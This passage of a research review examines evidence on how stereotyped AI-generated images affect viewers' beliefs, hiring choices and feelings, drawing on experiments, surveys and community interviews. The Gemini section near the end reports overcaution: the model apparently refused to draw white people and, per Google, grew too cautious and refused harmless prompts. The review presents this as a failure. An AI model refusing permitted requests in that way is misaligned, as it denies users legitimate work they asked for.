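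Participants then took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure associations that people may be unwilling or unable to report. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts each by pressing one of two keys. In one round, words for men ("he", "male") share a key with words for brilliance ("genius", "smart"), and words for women share the other key with words for friendliness ("kindly", "chatty"). Another round swaps the pairing. People who associate brilliance with men tend to be faster in the first round. The score is the difference in average reaction time between the rounds, divided by the standard deviation of the person's reaction times. Zero means no difference, and a positive score means a stronger association between men and brilliance.

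In the table, a positive d means less bias than in the comparison group that saw only objects.

| Pictures of each occupation | Study | Average score, with comparison group's score | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four fit the stereotype | 1 | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.05 (−0.16 to 0.27) |
| Three fit it, one chosen at random | 1 | 0.15 (0.20) | 0.13 (−0.09 to 0.34) |
| Two women and two men | 1 | 0.22 (0.20) | −0.07 (−0.28 to 0.14) |
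| Two women and two men | 3 | 0.17 (0.14) | −0.08 (−0.29 to 0.13) |
| All four go against the stereotype | 1 | 0.10 (0.20) | 0.29 (0.07 to 0.50) |
| All four go against the stereotype | 2 | 0.11 (0.15) | 0.13 (−0.09 to 0.34) |
| All four go against the stereotype | 3 | 0.17 (0.14) | −0.08 (−0.29 to 0.14) |

The experiment found no increase in bias from stereotypical pictures. Both groups that saw them scored slightly lower than the comparison group, though the differences could easily be due to chance. For the sets in which every picture fitted the stereotype, the interval excludes an increase of more than 0.16 standard deviations, which is about 0.05 on the test's scale, or a quarter of the comparison group's score. For the more realistic sets with one random picture, it excludes an increase of more than 0.09 standard deviations. An auditor whose smallest effect of interest was 0.10 standard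 deviations could therefore rule out an immediate increase of that size for the sets with one random picture, but not for the fully stereotypical sets.

Sim and colleagues suggest that the association was already strong and that a short session was too little to strengthen it. The test had room for higher scores, though. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.34, so roughly one person in six probably scored above 0.54. More likely, people learned nothing new from 48 pictures that matched what they already expected.

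Another limitation is that the test measures how strongly people associate men with brilliance, which pictures of people in different jobs don't show directly. Someone could come away more convinced that physicists are men without associating men any more strongly with genius. The null result is therefore good evidence about the association between men and brilliance, but weak evidence about beliefs concerning jobs.

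Pictures that went against the stereotype reduced bias in Study 1, and the result remained significant after correction for the four comparisons with the object group. In Study 2, bias was lower than among people who had seen no pictures (d = 0.21, interval 0.001 to 0.42), but not significantly lower than among those who had seen only objects. Study 3 found no effect. Sim and colleagues note that they ran it in February 2025, just after the presidential inauguration, when heavy news coverage of diversity programmes and AI may have left people tired of the subject, but they could not test this explanation. Averaged over the three studies, the effect relative to the object group is about 0.11 (interval −0.01 to 0.23), so a small benefit is plausible but the evidence for it is weak.

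In Study 2, the reduction appeared among women (d = 0.32) but not men (d = −0.03). The difference between the sexes was not quite significant, so it is more a lead for further research than a finding.

None of the pictures changed what participants in Study 1 said they believed about gender and brilliance. More frequent users of image generators held more sexist views, but this is only a correlation. The generators may have influenced them, or frequent users may differ from other people for unrelated reasons.

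### Estimates of who does a job

Answers shift more when the questions are about the people in the pictures. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki ran four preregistered experiments, filing their plan before they collected the data. Participants looked at six pictures, described the person in each, and then estimated a percentage. Some saw output from Stable Diffusion XL, and others saw a more varied set from the researchers' modified versions of the model. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

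| Question | Stereotypical set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage of American chefs, dietitians or journalists are White? | All White; no significant change | One person of each of six races; lower estimate |
| What percentage of American accountants, mathematicians or tailors are men? | All men; higher estimate | Half men; lower estimate |
| What percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards? | All bearded; higher estimate | Varied facial hair; lower estimate |
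| What percentage of Middle Eastern women cover their heads? | All covered; higher estimate | Half covered; lower estimate |

The 2024 text gives the direction of these effects but not their size. For a rough idea of scale, *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 experiment by Kay in which image search results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the shifts in estimates as increases and decreases in bias, but they compared the estimates with those of people who had seen no pictures, not with the true percentages. A varied set of pictures in which one chef in six is White could push someone's estimate of the share of White chefs below the true figure. The experiments show that pictures change people's estimates, but not whether the estimates become more accurate.

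The experiments also leave open whether participants' beliefs changed for longer than a few minutes. For each picture, participants had to note the trait being studied, such as the person's gender or facial hair, so by the final question they had in effect just counted six men out of six. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Others may have known little about tailors and reasonably used the only information in front of them. That would be a real change of belief, though perhaps a fragile one.

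The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had, but this made no significant difference to their estimates. This suggests that careful reasoning played a limited part, because neither an artist's drawings nor a generator's output is good evidence about the American workforce, yet both changed the estimates. The pictures probably made certain people easier to call to mind. If so, the effect could fade quickly, or return whenever similar pictures appear.

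*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment that used many more pictures and tested the same people before and after they saw them. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results were White men. The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, they looked at photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. One group then saw a series of screens with three of the generated headshots each, for a second and a half per screen, while a control group saw abstract patterns called fractals instead. Both groups then repeated the first task.

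Participants who saw the headshots chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% afterwards. In the control group, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by 7 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 13 points (d = 0.46), so the effect could be anything from negligible to quite large. Glickman and Sharot report that a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

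This experiment avoids some of the weaknesses of the estimation task. Participants didn't have to label anyone's gender or race, and the final choice involved new faces. But they knew that the generated pictures showed financial managers, and the second test came right after them, so some participants may still have noticed the connection.

Another experiment tested whether pictures influence people more than text does. For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) recruited a nationally representative American sample, and 423 people completed the task. One group searched Google for images of 22 occupations, another searched for news text about them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with men or women. Searching for images led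 to more strongly gendered ratings than searching for text.

This is probably because a sentence such as "The doctor administered the test" doesn't mention the doctor's gender, while a photograph of a doctor nearly always suggests one. The result is useful to a publisher deciding whether to illustrate a leaflet, but less useful for choosing between two image generators, because the researchers didn't assign people to see stereotyped or balanced pictures. Google's results were also only moderately skewed overall. Across 685 occupations, men made up about 57.5% of the people in the average occupation's images, compared with 54% in the American labour statistics.

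### Hiring choices and picture choices

Beliefs about who does a job matter most if they affect decisions. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested whether they do, using hypothetical hiring choices. They chose four occupations that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). In the main experiment, 130 participants saw a page of image search results for each one. The people shown were 90% men for some occupations and 50% men for others. Before and after seeing the images, participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They then chose between a male and a female applicant.

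After seeing the even sets, participants named a woman as the more likely member of the occupation in 58% of answers, compared with 31% after the mostly male sets. The published test statistics imply that participants hired the woman about 64% of the time after the even sets and 39% after the mostly male ones. This difference of 25 percentage points (interval 16 to 33) is among the largest effects in this research.

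The even sets seem to have caused most of the shift in beliefs. Before seeing any pictures, participants already leaned towards men, and the mostly male sets didn't change this significantly. In a second experiment, with 137 people, mostly male sets did make participants lean further towards men, though sets that were 70% women had a stronger effect in the other direction. Nobody made a hiring choice before seeing the pictures, so the experiments can't show whether the male sets reduced the hiring of women or the other sets increased it.

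Vlasceanu and Amodio estimate that about two thirds of the effect on hiring came through participants' beliefs about the typical member of the occupation. This is plausible, but the researchers randomised only the pictures, not the beliefs. Participants stated their belief just before they chose an applicant, and some may have made their choice match what they had just said.

Unfamiliar occupations can show how pictures create an expectation where people had none. They probably overstate the effect for familiar jobs, about which people already have opinions. The hiring task also gave participants very little information. A real employer reads an application and may conduct an interview, and nobody gained or lost a job in this experiment. The experiment by Alvero and colleagues on attractive generated faces has the same limit.

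*Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults on how people choose which generated picture to use. According to JoVE's summary, which gives no effect sizes, people were more likely to choose a stereotypical picture when the generator offered more of them. The summary attributes this to both the range of pictures offered and people's existing biases.

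When users choose which generated picture to publish, a skew in the model's output becomes a skew in what people publish, even if nobody's beliefs change. If three of the four pictures fit a stereotype and the user picks one at random, the published picture will fit it 75% of the time. An experimenter has to compare users' choices with that figure to see whether they correct the skew, pass it on or add to it.

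Gao and colleagues also examined whether awareness of the stereotypes helps. People sometimes corrected their choices when they considered a stereotype harmful, but kept choosing stereotypes they considered harmless. A publisher who relies on editors to notice problems may therefore catch a demeaning picture but miss a long series of pictures showing only male engineers, since no single one seems objectionable.

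### Distress without a measurable change in beliefs

Wang and colleagues tested for both pragmatic and experiential harm, using mistakes in photo search rather than generated images. For example, a phone's photo search for "oven" may return a picture of a woman with no oven in it. This mistake fits a stereotype, while the same mistake with a picture of a man goes against it.

The researchers first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with men or women. A majority of those asked about each object agreed on a stereotype for only 13 objects, such as handbags with women and ties with men. For 18 objects, including keyboards, nobody reported a stereotype, even though earlier machine-learning research had treated keyboards as stereotypically male. Auditors who measure an association should therefore check whether other people see it as a stereotype.

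For the test of pragmatic harm, 600 people each saw a page of eight search results with three mistakes. In one version, the mistakes were pictures of women that the software had wrongly matched to "oven". In another, they were pictures of men. A third version kept all eight pictures from the first but changed the search word to "bowl", which worked because every photograph with an oven also had a bowl. The researchers also used a second pair of objects, a hair dryer and a toothbrush.

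Participants described the page, added tags and captions to pictures, looked at the page again and answered questions. Online workers like them often tag and caption pictures to produce training data for AI. The researchers checked, for example, whether people who had seen the stereotypical mistakes were quicker to mention the oven when the picture showed a woman. The questions covered who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, how warm and competent women are, feelings towards women, and sexist attitudes. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant effect on any of the measures.

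The exposure was only three software mistakes, which are unlikely to change anyone's view of women. With about 200 people in each group, the study would also probably have missed effects much smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues think the harms of stereotypes are too diffuse and slow to show up in a short experiment, and recommend long-term observation.

A separate study did find experiential harm. In it, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different mistakes, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). On average, mistakes that fitted a stereotype scored 0.62 points higher than neutral ones. The difference was 1.06 points among women (interval 0.64 to 1.47) and 0.18 among men (−0.23 to 0.59). The average difference among women could mean that every woman found the stereotypical mistakes slightly worse, or that about 12% rated neutral mistakes 0 and stereotypical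 ones 9 while the rest rated both the same.

A larger study with 300 people and 60 objects measured how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed participants felt. Stereotypical mistakes again scored higher than neutral ones, by 0.67 points among women and 0.33 among men. Women also rated stereotypical mistakes 0.25 points worse than mistakes that went against a stereotype, while men rated the mistakes that went against a stereotype 0.34 points worse.

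Wearable items accounted for much of this reversal. Men reported more harm when the software matched lipstick to a man than when it matched lipstick to a woman. Women's ratings for wearable items moved in the same direction, but less. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, so it needs confirmation. They suggest two explanations, neither of which they measured. Some men may feel such mistakes threaten their masculinity, or the ratings may partly reflect hostility towards transgender people.

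Wang and colleagues argue that designers should give such reactions less weight if they come from prejudice. This seems right, but it means an auditor can't decide whether a picture is harmful from reported feelings alone. Taking every report at face value might lead the auditor to ask for fewer pictures of men in make-up. But to discount some reports, the auditor needs a reason that would apply equally to reactions they sympathise with. For example, they might give more weight to reactions to pictures that rank a group below others than to reactions to pictures that merely depart from what viewers expect of men or women.

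Another limit, common to most ratings of this kind, is that the researchers asked people directly how harmful each mistake was, which invites them to look for harm. Someone who noticed the same mistake while searching for a holiday photograph might feel less harm, or might feel more after the tenth time. Generated pictures also differ because a woman next to an oven is not a mistake if the user asked for someone cooking.

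### Why the results differ

The type of outcome measured explains much of the disagreement. Pictures had the clearest effects on questions that closely matched what they showed, such as who works as a tailor or who looks like a financial manager. Effects were smaller or absent on questions that required a further inference, such as whether men are more brilliant or women less competent. Sim and colleagues found no change in stated beliefs about brilliance either, so the difference is not simply between automatic and conscious beliefs. A careers leaflet could therefore change which jobs girls think women do without changing how clever they think women are. Testing a hypothesis about course choices requires measuring those choices, or at least interest in the subject.

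#### Comparison groups

Whether stereotypical pictures appear to increase bias can depend on the comparison group. In Study 1, people who saw only stereotypical pictures scored 0.18 on the association test, people who saw only counter-stereotypical ones scored 0.10, and people who saw objects scored 0.20. This suggests that the counter-stereotypical pictures lowered bias and the stereotypical ones had no effect. Without the group that saw objects, a researcher might have concluded from the difference of about 0.25 standard deviations between the other two groups that stereotypical pictures increase bias.

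To learn whether seeing a generator's pictures leaves people worse off, an auditor should compare people who saw them with people who saw no such pictures. To choose between two generators, the auditor should compare people who saw output from each. Many auditors ask for an even split of men and women, but the evidence that this reduces viewers' bias is weak. The group that saw an even split scored 0.22, slightly more biased than the group that saw only stereotypes. In the hiring experiment, however, women fared much better with the even sets than with the mostly male ones.

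*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose personality traits for strangers' faces, first on their own and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. Allan and colleagues argue that, without a baseline of unaided choices, nobody can tell whether AI has amplified a bias or merely reflected one that people already had. Their AI recommended words and did not generate pictures, so the experiments are more useful as an example of study design than as evidence about images.

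#### Dose

Studies that showed people more pictures did not always find larger effects. Six pictures changed people's estimates of who works as a tailor, while 48 didn't increase the association between men and brilliance. Within a single task, however, repetition can matter a lot. In another of their experiments, Glickman and Sharot asked people to judge whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them the answer from an AI that labeled groups "sad" too often. Over 300 rounds, the share of "sad" answers that participants gave before seeing the AI's answer rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last.

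That AI gave verdicts on a question participants were trying to answer, so they had a reason to learn from it. They learned more when they knew it was an AI than when they thought it was another person. In the experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, the AI label made no significant difference, perhaps because people treat an AI's judgement as expert advice but don't treat pictures that way. It would be risky to assume that seeing many generated pictures affects people in the same way as getting many answers from an adviser. Outside the laboratory, people also see photographs, films and actual colleagues, which may weaken or strengthen the effect of generated pictures.

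#### Delay

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of seeing the images. Guilbeault and colleagues followed up with participants after three days, and Sim and colleagues retested some Study 1 participants about ten weeks later without showing them more pictures. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether their effect lasted.

A simple model shows why this matters for people who see such pictures regularly. Suppose that each exposure shifts a belief by *e*, and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift remains by the time of the next exposure. After many exposures, the total shift just after each one approaches

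*e* ÷ (1 − *r*).

If each worksheet shifts a pupil's estimate by 1 percentage point and half of the shift remains by the next worksheet, the total shift levels off at 2 points. If 90% remains, it levels off at 10 points. An experiment that tests people once, immediately after they see the pictures, would give the same result in both cases. This model is crude because real effects may shrink as people get used to the pictures. Still, a second test after a realistic gap would improve the estimate of the total shift more than another immediate test would.

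The people tested also differ from many of the people harm hypotheses are about. Nearly all were adults recruited online, and most were American. Glickman and Sharot suspect that children may adopt an AI's biases more readily because their ideas are still forming. If so, experiments on adults would underestimate the effect of classroom pictures. Testing this would require a school's cooperation, pupils who see the pictures over a term or more, and an outcome to measure, such as the courses they later choose.

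## Surveys and interviews with users and depicted groups

An auditor can also ask people what they think of generated images. The answers are easy to misread, because people may be talking about what they want an image to show, what they find hurtful, or what they think others will conclude from it. A man might want pictures of nurses to show mostly women but not find a picture of a male nurse hurtful. A blind woman might not be hurt by a picture of a blind beggar but worry that employers who see it will think blind people can't work.

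### Which gender mix people prefer

Richter and colleagues surveyed 719 Americans, a sample representative of the country in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first answered questions such as how many out of ten firefighters are men, mixed with unrelated questions to disguise the survey's purpose. Each then saw eleven images of one social category and judged which was appropriate. Every image showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from zero to ten. The categories were chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists. In American English a kindergartner is usually a child, but participants estimated that only 21% of kindergartners were male, so most probably had teachers in mind.

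On average, people preferred a mix closer to their own estimate than to an equal split. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the preferred and estimated shares did not differ significantly. For the other three categories, people preferred a somewhat more equal mix than they estimated. For example, they estimated that 80% of chief executives are men but preferred about 66%.

Individual answers varied much more than these averages suggest:

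| Preferred image | All six categories | Chief executives | Firefighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the participant's estimate | 26% | 18% | 32% |
| Same majority gender, but a smaller majority | 24% | 43% | 14% |
| Five men and five women | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| The other gender in the majority | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| Same majority gender, but a larger majority | 27% | 12% | 37% |

The remaining 6% or so had estimated an equal split or misjudged which gender was in the majority.

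For firefighters, 28% of participants wanted fewer men than they had estimated and 37% wanted more, so the averages match closely partly because opposite preferences cancelled out. Across all categories, 14% chose an image with only the more common gender, although their own estimate included both. Richter and colleagues think these people wanted a typical example. About a third of participants chose an image exactly one person away from their estimate, and some may have tried to match it but forgotten their earlier answer.

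Men and women gave similar answers, as did people with high and low scores on a sexism questionnaire. But participants' preferences followed their beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. A generator that matched labour statistics exactly could still look biased to someone who misjudges those statistics. AlDahoul and colleagues found that six pictures were enough to shift people's estimates of who does a job, so a generator might gradually change which mix of people its users consider appropriate. Richter and colleagues recommend research on such feedback loops.

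They also stress that preferences can't determine what is ethical. Designers may have good reasons to choose a different mix, but should then state their value judgements openly. Respondents might also change their minds after thinking about the principles behind each option, which the survey did not ask them to do.

Sim and colleagues asked a similar question in Study 3, after participants had seen pictures of people in different occupations or only pictures of objects. The 525 participants chose one policy for how generators should show men and women at work:

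- 44% chose accurate numbers, even if these show inequality.
- 32.4% chose equal numbers.
- 18.3% said it doesn't matter.
- 4% chose more women than men if this helps reduce inequality, which Sim and colleagues call the counter-stereotypic option.
- 1.3% chose numbers that exaggerate existing gaps.

The least popular policy is the closest to how Stable Diffusion XL depicted software developers, with 2 women in 100 images.

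Equal numbers had far more support here than in the survey by Richter and colleagues, probably because of the format. Someone who leaned mildly towards equality could choose an image of six or seven men in the earlier survey, but had to choose between whole policies in this one. An auditor who cites either figure as "what users want" should therefore also report the question asked.

Women's answers varied significantly with the images they had just seen (p = 0.026), but men's did not (p = 0.94). Women who had seen only objects most often chose accurate numbers, while those who had seen an even mix or only counter-stereotypical pictures most often chose equal numbers. Men preferred accurate numbers whatever they had seen. However, the pictures made no significant difference to how acceptable participants rated each policy, so the shift among women needs confirmation. Sim and colleagues suggest,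 but did not test, that women respond more to pictures that favour their own group. If the shift is real, a survey of people who have mostly seen stereotyped output may underestimate how many would like an equal mix once they saw one.

### What people find hurtful

Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, interviewed 14 users of Stable Diffusion from 12 countries. Each user viewed 50 images for each of two prompts matching their own identity, such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from Egypt". Some complaints were about gender proportions. A British woman expected roughly equal numbers of men and women for "person from the UK" but saw mostly men. However, many of the strongest objections were to images that showed the right gender.

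A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh saw nobody who looked like her among 50 pictures of Bangladeshi women. A Venezuelan woman noticed that 8 of the 50 pictures of Venezuelan women were black squares, which meant the safety filter had blocked them as too sexual. Some of the others showed women with little or no clothing, and she was too angry to talk for the first few minutes of the exercise. Counting the women in the pictures would not have revealed a problem in either set. Dropping the blocked pictures as missing data would also have removed some of the clearest evidence of sexualisation.

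All three non-binary interviewees were unhappy with the pictures of non-binary people. One called them "women-lite", and another saw feminine faces with masculine features added. Software that sorts faces into men and women can't detect this problem, and adding a third label hardly helps. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, a labelling model with a "nonbinary" option applied it to 332 of 5,675,715 people (about one in 17,000), which was too few to analyse.

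A picture can also be unexpected without being hurtful. In a separate exercise, Ghosh and colleagues asked 133 online workers to choose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and rank them by how well they matched expectations. Software rated one picture as the third most typical of the set, but 39 workers ranked it last. This is good evidence of a mismatch between the model and its users, but the workers did not say whether the picture offended them.

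Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants suggested prompts, then discussed what the generators got right and wrong. The discussions revealed three kinds of failure. Some images missed the subject, as when a prompt for *Heer Ranjha*, a Punjabi love story, produced pictures of a man without Heer, the woman he loves. Others replaced a smaller culture with a dominant one, as when pictures of Bangladesh's war of independence showed Indian-looking soldiers. Still others repeated clichés, as when a prompt about people spending their day in Peshawar, a Pakistani city with old markets and carved woodwork, produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws.

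One participant, an academic from the Dalit community at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, objected that pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but no songs, dances or celebrations. When the prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the model drew an upper-caste celebration. An auditor would need to know about caste to notice this, and few fairness researchers study it. In *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations*, Ghosh (2026) reviewed ten years of research and found that it concentrated on some marginalised groups and overlooked many others.

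Disabled people have reported similar problems. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) describes eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who repeatedly saw the same few clichés. These included people who looked sad, lonely or incapable, according to *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026). Some pictures emphasised a wheelchair or other equipment over the person, which participants called dehumanising. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites a survey with much the same findings, whose participants also noticed little variety in gender, age and race.

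Better prompts may not solve these problems. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (Bennett, Kane and Harrington, 2025), 21 people with disabilities or health conditions wrote and edited their own prompts, but their edits mostly failed to improve the pictures.

### What people think others will conclude

Many people worry more about what outsiders will think than about their own reaction. An Indian participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues said that people abroad often ask her whether India is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. Other participants feared that image generators would make such ideas seem normal, or that young people growing up abroad would lose touch with their own culture.

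A Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, which took part in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), wanted pictures of blind students and blind people at work. It hoped to counter a common belief in Kenya that educating blind children is unimportant because they will have few job prospects.

People who make these predictions about third parties often have years of experience of how strangers treat them, so an auditor should take the predictions seriously. But their experience comes mainly from films, news and personal encounters, and does not show how much generated images add. In experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, pictures changed viewers' estimates of how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads, which makes the worry plausible. To test the Kenyan organisation's concern, a researcher could show sighted parents pictures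 of blind people either at work or begging, then ask whether a blind child should go to secondary school.

### From complaints to tests

Interviews are a good source of harm hypotheses because participants notice patterns that an auditor would not think to measure. After hearing the phrase "women-lite" in interviews, Ghosh and colleagues compared the model's non-binary faces with its faces for "woman" and "man". Similarity scores were 0.64 to 0.78 with the faces for "woman" and 0.38 to 0.46 with those for "man", which supports the interviewees' impression that the model depicts non-binary people as a variation on women.

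Another of their checks is less convincing. Two interviewees complained that the faces in their sets all looked alike, and Ghosh and colleagues took similarity scores of 0.62 to 0.79 and 0.60 to 0.77 as confirmation. However, the scores for plain "person" were higher, at 0.67 to 0.83. The faces may have been too alike in all three sets, but these scores don't show that the two groups fared worse.

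Researchers can also test complaints on far more images than a focus group could discuss. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) describes a benchmark for disability stereotypes that contains 119,680 images from 17 models and includes comparison prompts that don't mention disability. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues used interviews with community members to write scoring rules that an AI model can apply.

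*Measuring Preferred Representation* trains a separate scoring model for each group. The organisation for people with vision impairments took part, along with a Kenyan organisation for people of short stature and an American one for little people. Each collected 400 photographs of its members as they wanted others to see them. A leader from each organisation then rated up to 300 generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained that group's model to predict the ratings.

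On new images, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the leader's ratings was 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50 for the three groups, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. For CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image matches its prompt, the correlations were only 0.10, 0.02 and 0.13. A picture can therefore follow its prompt closely and still show people in a way they dislike. The trained models also outperformed the strongest existing alternative for each group, but the differences were not statistically significant.

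Each group's scores depend on one person's judgement. The leaders had consulted group members beforehand, but when one leader rated some images again, the new ratings agreed only moderately with the earlier ones (0.54, where 1 is perfect). The researchers had removed the most offensive images to protect the leaders, so the models may not recognise the worst pictures.

Asking people can directly test a hypothesis about experiential harm, because the reported feeling is the outcome. To test whether Venezuelan women find a generator's pictures of them degrading, an auditor could recruit a broad sample of Venezuelan women, show some of them these pictures and others more ordinary portraits, and compare their answers to neutrally worded questions. The interviews by Ghosh and colleagues show that at least one Venezuelan woman was very upset, which is enough to justify this larger study.

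Interviews can't establish how common such a reaction is. Even if the three non-binary interviewees had been a random sample, their unanimous dislike would be compatible with a true rate as low as 29% among non-binary users. In fact they volunteered, and they looked at 50 images per prompt, when most users would see only a few. All 36 participants in the study by Qadri and colleagues spoke English, and 17 were academic researchers. Both papers warn against generalising from their samples.

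Small samples can miss a harm. If one person in ten in a group would object to something, interviews with 14 randomly chosen members would miss all of these people 23% of the time, and interviews with three would miss them 73% of the time. It is therefore only weak evidence that a generator is harmless if nobody complains in a few focus groups.

### When users and a depicted group disagree

*Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked 103 American adults to imagine that they needed pictures for a presentation about people with disabilities. Each participant rated their willingness to use ten images on a seven-point scale. Eight of the images contained a stereotype that disabled people had identified in earlier research, such as a pitiful expression or superhero imagery. The average rating was 4.08 for the stereotyped images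 and 4.77 for the others.

Some participants then read a one-page guide to these stereotypes. Their willingness to use the stereotyped images fell by about 0.6 points, significantly more than among people who had not read it. But participants who recognised a stereotype did not always want to avoid it. Many wanted the person to "look" disabled, and some accepted a stereotype to achieve this.

Users understandably want a picture in a presentation about blindness to show that someone is blind. Thieme and colleagues point out that viewers often need a visible sign, such as a cane, to recognise this. A cane works as well as a blindfold and avoids the stereotype, so users and blind people may disagree less than it seems.

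Disabled participants tended to rate the stereotyped images lower than other participants did, according to an online summary of *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*. But "disabled participants" is too broad a category for judging any particular picture. Of the 103 participants, 35 were disabled and only one was blind or visually impaired. Two disabled participants first gave the highest rating for use to a picture of a person in a blindfold, then changed it to the lowest when they recognised the stereotype.

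Asking the general public can be misleading. Thieme and colleagues cite a study by Hall and colleagues in which people from outside a region tended to prefer exaggerated, stereotypical images of it and overlook realistic ones. A large sample doesn't help if the depicted group is small. If 2% of respondents belong to the group and rate a picture 1 out of 7, while everyone else rates it 6, the average is 5.9. An auditor should therefore report the group's ratings separately and recruit enough of its members to estimate them well.

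Users are well placed to judge whether an image suits their purpose, but they can't decide for someone else whether it is insulting. A majority's preference for realistic gender proportions therefore doesn't answer the Venezuelan woman's objection. The two are compatible, because a generator could show the gender mix that users prefer and also stop showing Venezuelan women undressed.

The disagreement is harder to resolve when users want the stereotype itself. An auditor could then ask how much a user would lose by choosing another picture, who will see the stereotyped one, and what the depicted people object to in it. An objection shouldn't automatically rule out a picture, since some objections may come from prejudice, as Wang and colleagues suspected of some men who disliked seeing men matched with lipstick.

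Members of a group also disagree. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), an interview study of ChatGPT's writing, non-binary participants disliked what ChatGPT wrote about non-binary people. They were divided over its responses about an unspecified "person". Some welcomed the neutrality, while others felt it ignored them. An organisation or a single leader who speaks for a group may leave out these disagreements.

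People who feel left out of generated images sometimes ask for only a little representation. An Indian man interviewed by Ghosh and colleagues lived in a city but saw only rural people in his set of images. He accepted that most pictures of a largely rural country would show rural people, but had hoped that one or two in 50 would look like him. An auditor could turn this into a threshold of 2% to 4%. Even at 4%, a set of 50 pictures would include nobody from a city 13% of the time, and a user who saw only four pictures would see nobody from a city 85% of the time.

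## Evidence from deployed systems and reported incidents

In most audits, experiments and interviews, researchers decide which pictures people see. Once a generator is in public use, people request things that no auditor thought to test, publish some pictures and discard others, and sometimes complain. Evidence from public use is closer to the harms that auditors worry about, but it is harder to interpret because nobody controls who sees what.

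### Gemini's historical pictures

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes an outcry within three weeks over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the feature and published an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

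Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of Google Search, explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users who ask for football players or a person walking a dog may want that, but the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range is clearly wrong. He added that the model had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless prompts. He did not explain whether the tuning changed users' prompts or the model itself.

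A metric deviation can shrink while the pictures become less accurate. Suppose an auditor sorts people into four racial groups, takes an equal split as the reference, and asks for pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A generator that draws only white soldiers deviates from the reference by 75 percentage points. One that draws equal numbers from each group deviates by zero, although about three quarters of its pictures give a false impression of the German army. Raghavan published no counts, so Gemini's deviation is unknown.

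The Gemini episode is good evidence against using one target for every prompt. Richter and colleagues point out that historical facts can settle whether a picture of a particular period is accurate, but statistics about today's chief executives don't settle how a generator should draw "a CEO". An auditor who tested Gemini only on present-day occupations might well have approved the tuning that failed on prompts for Vikings.

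Some of the failures did not involve a reference distribution. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a prompt that should produce exactly what the user requested. Refusing that prompt but drawing a Black veterinarian on request would be a quality-of-service failure.

The episode is much weaker evidence about stereotyping. Google overcorrected in some contexts, but this doesn't show that the original skew was harmless or that varied pictures of football players are harmful. Raghavan also gave no evidence on whether the false pictures changed what viewers believed about history. The harm that Google acknowledged was offence. In a note seen by NPR (2024), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". That supports a hypothesis of experiential harm, but it doesn't show how many people took offence or whether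 they objected to the false history, the refusals or both.

### Suspect images in police work

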